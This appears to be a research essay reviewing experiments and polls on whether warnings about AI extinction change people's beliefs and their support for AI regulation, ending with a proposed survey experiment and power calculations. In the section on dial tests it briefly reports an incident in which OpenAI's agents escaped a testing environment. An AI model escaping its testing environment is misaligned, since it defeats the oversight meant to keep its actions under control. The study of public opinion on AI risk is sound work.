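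One check is whether the speaker could explain the plan to the audience without spoiling it. "I doubt you'll agree with me about extinction, but I think these models need licences even if I'm wrong, and here is why" passes easily. It also makes regulation a focal issue, so listeners can argue back, and any change of mind would come from ordinary persuasion. If an insider relied on the leniency contract instead, a listener could spoil her plan by asking what she wanted the government to do.

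## What do experiments on AI warnings show about regulation and extinction beliefs?

Experiments usually find that a warning about AI catastrophe makes people think catastrophe is more likely. The hypothesis about ML insiders predicts instead that belief in extinction will stay the same while support for regulation rises. The experiments don't refute this hypothesis, because researchers have mostly varied the warning's content, not its source.

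### Do warnings change the belief in extinction?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms such as biased systems, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in content.

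The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the third experiment rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

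The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics often say, and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this difference. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that talk of extinction could still distract regulators and funders even if it doesn't distract individual readers.

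The messages mainly changed the views they targeted, which is the result most relevant to the leniency contract. Existential risk and present harms are both dangers of the same technology, yet a message that changed people's views of one had little reliable effect on their views of the other. Coppock and Green's opinion pieces had produced the same pattern with taxes and banking.

An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford found a change in the same direction. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles on how AI could cause a global disaster, either through misuse or by escaping control. A frightening article focused on the dangers, a hopeful one gave more space to promising ways of reducing them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among people who read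 nothing, 2 percent rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 9 percent of those who read the frightening article. The student wrote all three articles and did not vary who gave the warning.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, researchers gave 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia one of several stories about harm from AI, and every story increased concern about AI risks.

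A live speaker had a similar effect at Harvard in March 2026, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

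How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about it raised their estimate, and nobody in that group lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. These experts are weak evidence for the unmoved majority that the leniency contract describes, because there were only ten of them and they had arrived with estimates much like everyone else's. Soares was also not arguing for a minority view in that room, since 57 percent of the 89 already put the risk at 40 percent or more.

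The Harvard survey has other weaknesses. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. The survey's instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded is worth copying, though. Without it, someone who came to expect strict regulation might lower their estimate of extinction risk for that reason alone, and the warning would seem to have failed.

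### Does support for regulation rise as well?

The Oxford dissertation provides the clearest evidence because it measured both support for regulation and beliefs about extinction, and it had a control group. Compared with people who had read nothing, readers of all three articles were significantly more supportive of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

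Support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, but it did not differ significantly among the three articles, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Readers who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation. The hopeful article was less frightening, but it seems to have made up for this by persuading people that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest after the frightening article.

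The hopeful article had a smaller effect on perceived risk and at least as large an effect on support for regulation, which is close to the hypothesized pattern. But leniency towards the writer isn't needed to explain this result. The article described efforts to reduce the danger, and people who learn that a danger can be reduced have a reason to favour reducing it.

Surveys also link perceived AI risk to support for regulation. In seven countries, people who saw AI as high-risk were more supportive of regulating it, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while trust in technology companies was not significantly related to their support. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used 2023 survey responses from 1,099 Americans, people who perceived more risk were also more supportive of slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. These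 correlations can't show that convincing someone AI is dangerous would change their view of regulation, but they make ordinary persuasion a plausible explanation whenever a warning raises both perceived risk and support for regulation.

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing whether the *same people* changed on both issues, which averages can hide. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

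Wilson's percentages are consistent with anywhere from 4 to 48 percent of participants gaining support for regulation without becoming more concerned. The figure would be 4 percent if everyone who became more concerned also became more supportive, and 48 percent if the two groups overlapped as little as possible. The first case would be almost entirely ordinary persuasion, while the second would look very much like indirect change.

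The Harvard survey has the same limitation. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not ask about regulation. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent, a net gain of about 11 people. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer as before on the chance of extinction. The study doesn't report how many of the 11 were among those 54. Even if most were, their estimates could have changed, because the answer options were so wide that someone could move from 41 to 59 percent without changing their answer.

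Hoes and Gilardi may already have better data. They asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development and, in their second experiment, about support for AI policies. Their article focuses on the distraction question and reports no results for either. But the data are public, so another researcher could check whether headlines about extinction raised support for policy, and in whom. The second experiment had 3,000 people in four groups, or about 750 each if the groups were equal, so it could detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations.

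Supporting a policy is also different from acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. A person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives.

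Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Since Trippenbach and colleagues measured neither belief in extinction nor support for any particular law, their result is compatible with the Oxford one. A warning about extinction might make someone favour an AI regulator without making them write to Congress about it.

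### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Only one of these projects tested warnings from named insiders. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

In July, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. People who might previously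 have dismissed talk of catastrophe as scaremongering now found catastrophe plausible.

The summary doesn't name a client or give a sample size. Its main finding is that one line of argument for safety rules works with both liberals and conservatives, so it is best read as campaign research, although Engagious also tested a script from the opposing side. The August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

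Conservatives in the July round look a little like the listeners in the hypothesis. They rejected the warning about catastrophe, yet participants supported the six policies in the script, including federal safety testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe. But the script included explicit arguments for those policies, alongside complaints about jobs and harm to children. The summary contains no evidence that the executives' warnings raised support, and conservatives may have favoured a kill switch before the experiment.

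Musk, Altman and Amodei are poor examples of an in-group minority, because to most voters they are rich, unpopular outsiders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might listen more to a university researcher, though most of the public would still see one as an outside expert. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university AI researchers were among the trusted sources, although one person in five trusted nobody.

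AI warnings may persuade people even when the speaker doesn't resemble them. In the Oxford experiment, women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development, although most of the best-known people giving these warnings are men. This is weak evidence, because women might be even more supportive if they heard the case from other women.

None of these audiences were ML researchers, who would see an ML insider as one of their own group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It surveyed 111 AI experts about their objections to AI safety and their reactions to arguments for it. The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Many did not know specific ideas from AI safety research, yet 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers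 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field's figures suggest that an ML insider who tells colleagues only that they should take catastrophe seriously is repeating what most of them already think. To be in the minority, the insider would have to say something stronger, such as that catastrophe is likely. Field did not test whether the experts would respond differently to the same argument if it came from a colleague rather than an outsider.

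### How much room is left for support to rise?

Even a persuasive warning can't add much support to a policy that nearly everyone already favours. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found nearly three quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. Both institutes have an interest in AI policy, but Quinnipiac's similar result suggests that this did not greatly distort their figures.

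Support for regulation falls when the question makes people choose between options. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 percent agreed. Many people therefore want more regulation without being gloomy about AI. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), registered voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries.

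Suppose a warning wins over one in four of the people who don't yet favour a policy. The number of people an experiment needs in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, is roughly:

*people per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²*

Here *p* is the share in favour without the warning and *q* is the share in favour with it. The 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 in the earlier formula for detectable differences.

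| Policy question | In favour now | In favour after the warning | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | 86% | 89.5% | About 1,370 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 65% | 73.8% | About 430 |
| Strict rather than minimal regulation (Rutgers) | 59% | 69.3% | About 340 |
| Coordinating with other countries (Fox News) | 51% | 63.3% | About 250 |

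The warning is equally persuasive in every row, but detecting its effect on support for safety standards takes more than five times as many participants as detecting its effect on support for international coordination. A study of a few hundred people that measured support for safety standards would probably find no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that support for regulation had not changed.

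A scale that measures how strongly people support a policy leaves more room for their answers to change than a yes-or-no question does, and how much they care about the issue has even more room to change. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their two top issues. A warning might make AI a higher priority for voters without changing their opinions on extinction or regulation.

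### Did public opinion change after the warnings?

Polls from before and after a well-known warning offer a rough check on the experiments. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May. When YouGov repeated the question in November, the figure was 43 percent. So the statement did not produce a rise in concern that lasted through six months of other news.

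Liberals have since become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This fits the July dial tests, in which the executives' warnings convinced only liberals.

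Conservatives are therefore the most useful group to examine. Their belief about extinction did not change during three years of warnings, as the leniency contract predicts for a focal attitude. If the hypothesis applied to them, their support for regulation should have risen over the same period. Annenberg found that 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little, but without 2023 answers to the same question, we can't tell whether that is an increase.

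The polls taken around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 are harder to compare with Jain's poll from before the summer, because the questions differed. A week after the resignation, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The figure in Jain's poll was only 27 percent, but respondents were asked whether extinction was *likely*. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could answer no to that question and still call the risk moderate and say they were concerned.

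The closest match between polls from before and after Coxon's post is on the speed of AI development. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, a month after the post, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also barely changed between March and September.

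If insiders' warnings changed opinions on policy but not on extinction, we would expect views on whether AI is going too fast to have shifted at least somewhat, and there is no sign that they did. But this evidence is weak, because two pollsters asked slightly different questions and people can want AI to slow down without wanting a law. Many people may also have reacted to the message long before September, since *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before Coxon.

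### Which studies bear on the hypothesis?

The table shows what each study can contribute. A study can test the hypothesis only if it compares different kinds of speaker and has a result in both of the last two columns.

| Study | Source of the warning | Belief in extinction or catastrophe | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Newspaper-style headlines | Rose | Measured, but not reported in the article |
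| Oxford dissertation | Articles by the student | Rose, most after the frightening article | Rose after all three articles |
| Wilson | An explanatory article | 52% more concerned | 56% more supportive |
| Harvard event | Nate Soares, in person | Rose, except among experts | Not measured, but more people strongly agreed that the risk was a priority |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short campaign messages | Not measured | Not measured |
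| Engagious | Three executives, then an account of an incident | The executives convinced liberals only, and the incident did better | High whether or not people feared catastrophe |

The Oxford dissertation provides the most direct evidence on the hypothesis. It counts against the idea that warnings generally change views on regulation but not beliefs about extinction, because both changed, as in ordinary persuasion. Wilson's pilot also suggests this, but can't show which people changed which attitudes. The dial tests suggest that people can reject the warning and still favour regulation, as the hypothesis requires, but they don't suggest that the warning contributed to that support.

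No published experiment on AI warnings appears to have varied whether the speaker belonged to the audience's group or held a minority view. Engagious came closest by naming its speakers, but it compared them with an event rather than with another kind of person. Nobody has yet given ML researchers the same warning from a dissenting colleague and from a dissenting outsider, then asked them about both extinction and regulation.

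## How could the idea be tested for AI warnings?

A direct test would give people the same warning about extinction and vary only who they think it comes from. It would need three surveys: one to map people's attitudes to AI, one a few weeks later with the experiment, and a follow-up about a month after that. The surveys could go to both ML researchers and the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows this is practical. It reports one short experiment, about a company whose AI model seems to have experiences, given to about 1,200 AI researchers and members of the public.

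### Mapping the attitudes

The first survey would ask people how likely they think extinction is and what they think of about a dozen AI policies. As in Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's work, the answers would show how these attitudes are related and provide a baseline for measuring change.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) presents a map of this kind, which is based on a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and includes the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Support for legal rules depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned regulation was adequate. But the survey had only one yes-or-no question about whether AI needs legal rules, so the map can't show which policies lie closest to the fear. A new survey could keep a general question, such as the seven-point item in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*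 on whether AI requires regulation, and add questions about specific policies.

The map isn't enough on its own, because beliefs can go together across a society without being linked in individuals' minds. Research by Mark Brandt, which Grossmann describes in *How we connect our political beliefs*, also found this. Researchers should therefore ask a separate group whether an individual who came to fear extinction more would be likely to change their mind about each policy. The group should be separate because the question could alert people to links they had not noticed.

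Two kinds of policy would be especially useful to ask about. Licensing for powerful models could reduce the risk of extinction, and most people would see the connection. A ban on training AI on people's writing and pictures without permission would do almost nothing about extinction, but the same people may favour both. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether companies should be free to train on anything publicly available, and that question could be reused. If this ban is close to fear of extinction on the map but people see no link between them, it would be the closest AI equivalent of gun control in the experiment on gay soldiers.

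### The message and its source

Many ML researchers already think catastrophe deserves attention, so the message has to make a stronger claim to express a minority view. It could argue that AI will more likely than not cause human extinction this century, because developers can't check what goals a model has learned and may be unable to correct a model much more capable than they are. It would not mention laws, pauses or treaties.

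Researchers might dismiss a text written for the public. Field cites earlier work in which ML researchers preferred technical material by their peers to more philosophical writing. The two samples could therefore read different versions, as long as everyone within a sample read the same one.

The experimenters would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups:

| Group | What ML researchers learn about the source | What the American public learns about the source |
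|---|---|---|
| In-group minority | A few ML researchers hold this view | A few American ML researchers hold it |
| Out-group minority | A few cybersecurity researchers hold it | A few Canadian ML researchers hold it |
| In-group majority | Most ML researchers hold it | Most American ML researchers hold it |
| No source | Nothing | Nothing |
| Control | They read an unrelated text | They read an unrelated text |

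Outsiders should seem about as expert as insiders, so the public would hear only from ML researchers. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of group membership from the effect of competence. Political party would divide Americans more sharply than nationality, but a warning from a Democrat might itself suggest regulation. A European source might also bring the EU's AI law to mind. A small pilot study should check whether people see the American researchers as "one of us".

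The group that reads the warning without a source also provides a check on whether the text is persuasive. Earlier warnings about AI usually raised belief in catastrophe, so this one should too. If it doesn't, the text may be unpersuasive, and a lack of change among people told that it came from an in-group minority would be weak evidence about leniency. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a similar check. It mainly compared ways of describing AI, but it also had some participants read "Doomsday" articles to test whether one reading session could change views at all.

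The design has an ethical problem, because the experimenters would have to mislead some participants about expert opinion on a frightening subject. Some would be told that most ML researchers expect extinction and others that only a few do, which can't both be true. The experimenters could not correct the false claim until after the follow-up. They could leave out the group told that most researchers expect extinction, but then they could not tell leniency towards a dissenter from ordinary trust in one's own group.

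### What to ask, and in what order

After reading the message, participants would give their views on the policies, then estimate the probability of extinction, then give their opinion of the people behind the message. They would write down their thoughts about the message only after answering these questions, since listing thoughts first can change the answers. Assistants who don't know which source each participant saw would count the objections. Participants would also say whether they see the chance of extinction as a question of fact or of judgement, because Alvaro and Crano expect outsiders to be more persuasive on questions of fact.

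The format of the probability question can greatly change people's answers. In public surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2 percent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Participants should therefore get the same format every time, along with the Harvard survey's instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

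The researchers should also decide in advance how to summarize the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate at the Harvard event rose by about six points, while the median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The follow-up would repeat the questions, ideally under a different survey name so that participants don't guess what the researchers hope to find. Ordinary persuasion tends to fade: in Coppock and Green's experiment, the opinion pieces still affected views on their own subjects a month later, but less strongly. Under the leniency contract, belief in extinction should instead stay flat at first and rise later if the indirect change was large. The follow-up could also show people their answers on extinction and licensing and ask whether they fit together. When Keskintürk did something similar with inequality and social mobility,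 most people thought their answers were consistent, and people who think so have no obvious reason to rebalance them.

### Showing that belief in extinction stayed put

The hypothesis predicts that belief in extinction will not change. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, although psychologists often write as if it could. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result.

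A study can't show that a change is exactly zero, but it can show that any change is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest change they would care about in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one for a rise of at least that size and one for a fall of at least that size. If they can reject both, they can treat belief as unchanged for practical purposes. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the chosen bounds.

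Suppose people's estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers choose bounds of 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The in-group minority's readers average half a point above the control group. With 429 people in each group, the interval runs from about −1.7 to +2.7 points, which is inside the bounds. With 100 in each, it runs from about −4.2 to +5.2, so the smaller study finds no significant change but can't rule out one larger than 4 points.

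*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose the equivalence bounds. Where nothing else is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study can reliably detect. Isager and Fitzgerald describe an extension called three-sided testing, which also checks whether an effect is clearly larger than the bounds. That would suit the other half of the hypothesis, that support for regulation should rise by more than a trivial amount.

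### How many people?

The number of people needed per group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the difference, which comes from rearranging the earlier formula for detectable differences. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group. Halving the difference to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570. Equivalence tests need slightly more people.

The last column assumes that answers in the first survey correlate at 0.7 with later ones. If so, adjusting for the first-survey answers would cut the numbers roughly in half.

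| Aim | People per group | All five groups | Per group, using the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change of 0.2 | 393 | 1,965 | About 200 |
| Rule out a change of 0.2 | 429 | 2,145 | About 220 |
| Detect a change of 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,850 | About 800 |
| Rule out a change of 0.1 | 1,713 | 8,565 | About 875 |

The larger numbers are the realistic ones for comparing sources. If the in-group minority raised support for licensing by 0.2 and the out-group minority raised it by 0.1, the difference would be only 0.1.

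The hypothesis also requires both a rise in support and no change in belief. If each test has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and the two are independent, both will succeed only 64 percent of the time. With 542 people per group and no adjustment, each test has at least 90 percent power for an effect or bound of 0.2, and the chance of both succeeding is just over 80 percent.

Online survey companies can supply thousands of members of the public, but ML researchers are much harder to recruit. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 for its 2023 survey, offered payment and heard back from 15 percent. If the same share responded and a quarter of them skipped the second survey, five groups of 220 would require nearly 10,000 invitations, and five groups of 875 would require about 39,000. O'Donovan and colleagues identified more than 165,000 people who had published AI papers, so even the larger study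 is possible in principle. But they offered no payment, and their yield was only about 4 percent.

The invitation should describe the subject vaguely, as AI Impacts did with "the future of AI progress". Otherwise, researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction may not take part, and those who do could make the field look more lenient than it is.

### Ordinary caution

Even a well-run experiment could produce the predicted pattern for a reason unrelated to leniency. People often take precautions against things they think won't happen, as most people who buy fire insurance do.

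Suppose a licensing rule costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50. The rule is worth having if the chance of the loss is greater than 1 ÷ 50, or 2 percent. To someone who puts the chance at 1 percent, the rule is worth 0.5 units, which is less than it costs. If a warning moves that person to 3 percent, the rule is worth 1.5 units and they should support it. They would still say that extinction is unlikely, as they would have before the warning, so a crude questionnaire would show a change on regulation and none on extinction.

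An equivalence test could also miss a rise from 1 to 3 percent. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that rise is only 0.1 standard deviations, well within bounds of 4 points. Ruling it out would require bounds narrower than 2 points, and therefore more than 1,713 people per group without the baseline adjustment.

Researchers could instead analyse the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 3 percent counts as much as going from 10 to 30. If the standard deviation on that scale were a factor of ten, tripling an estimate would be a change of about 0.48 standard deviations. A test with bounds of 0.2 standard deviations would need only 429 people per group and could rule out a typical rise of more than about 60 percent. Zero has no logarithm, so the lowest answer offered would have to be something like "less than 1 in a million".

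A warning can also make people more cautious without changing how likely they think the harm is. If it makes someone see the loss as 200 units instead of 50, the probability at which the rule is worth supporting falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A person who has always estimated the probability at 1 percent now has reason to support the rule. The survey should therefore also ask how bad the outcome would be, what the rule would cost and whether it would work.

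People differ in how much risk they accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. It also notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have estimated the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 percent while their companies continue to build AI.

### Telling leniency from caution

| Result | Leniency | Ordinary caution |
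|---|---|---|
| Belief in extinction straight after an in-group minority's warning | No change, even on a sensitive scale | A small rise, or no change but a greater sense of what is at stake |
| Most effective source for licensing | The in-group minority | Whoever seems most credible, quite possibly the majority |
| Objections and opinion of the speaker | Fewer objections and a kinder opinion for the in-group minority | No special advantage for the in-group minority |
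| Support for the rule on training data | Rises after the in-group minority's warning | No change |
| People far below their own threshold for licensing | Become more supportive, like everyone else | Don't change |

The training rule most clearly separates caution from the leniency contract. It wouldn't make extinction any less likely, so a cautious person has no reason to want it more after reading about extinction. Under the leniency contract, support for the rule would depend more on how closely people associate it with the attitude the warning targets than on its usefulness.

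The last row depends on a question in the first survey: how high would the chance of extinction have to be before you supported licensing? Suppose two people both put the chance at 1 percent, but one has a threshold of 2 percent and the other a threshold of 20 percent. If a warning moves both estimates to 3 percent, caution gives only the first person a reason to start supporting licensing. The same is true if both stay at 1 percent but come to see the loss as four times as large, since their thresholds fall to 0.5 and 5 percent. Leniency gives no reason to expect this difference. But people may not know their own thresholds well, which would make the difference harder to detect.

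A simpler test would check whether participants whose estimate of extinction risk didn't change became more supportive of licensing, but these people may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they read the message. Coppock and Green make a similar objection to statistical methods that try to trace an effect through an intermediate attitude. Random assignment makes the groups comparable when they receive the message, but it doesn't determine who then changes their mind. Using thresholds from the first survey avoids this problem because participants state them before reading any message.

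Support for the training rule might rise by the same amount whoever gives the warning. That would count against caution, but it wouldn't favour leniency, because the message may simply have made people dislike AI. To support the leniency contract, the rise would have to be larger when the warning comes from a few members of the audience's own group than when it comes from a few outsiders or from most of the group.
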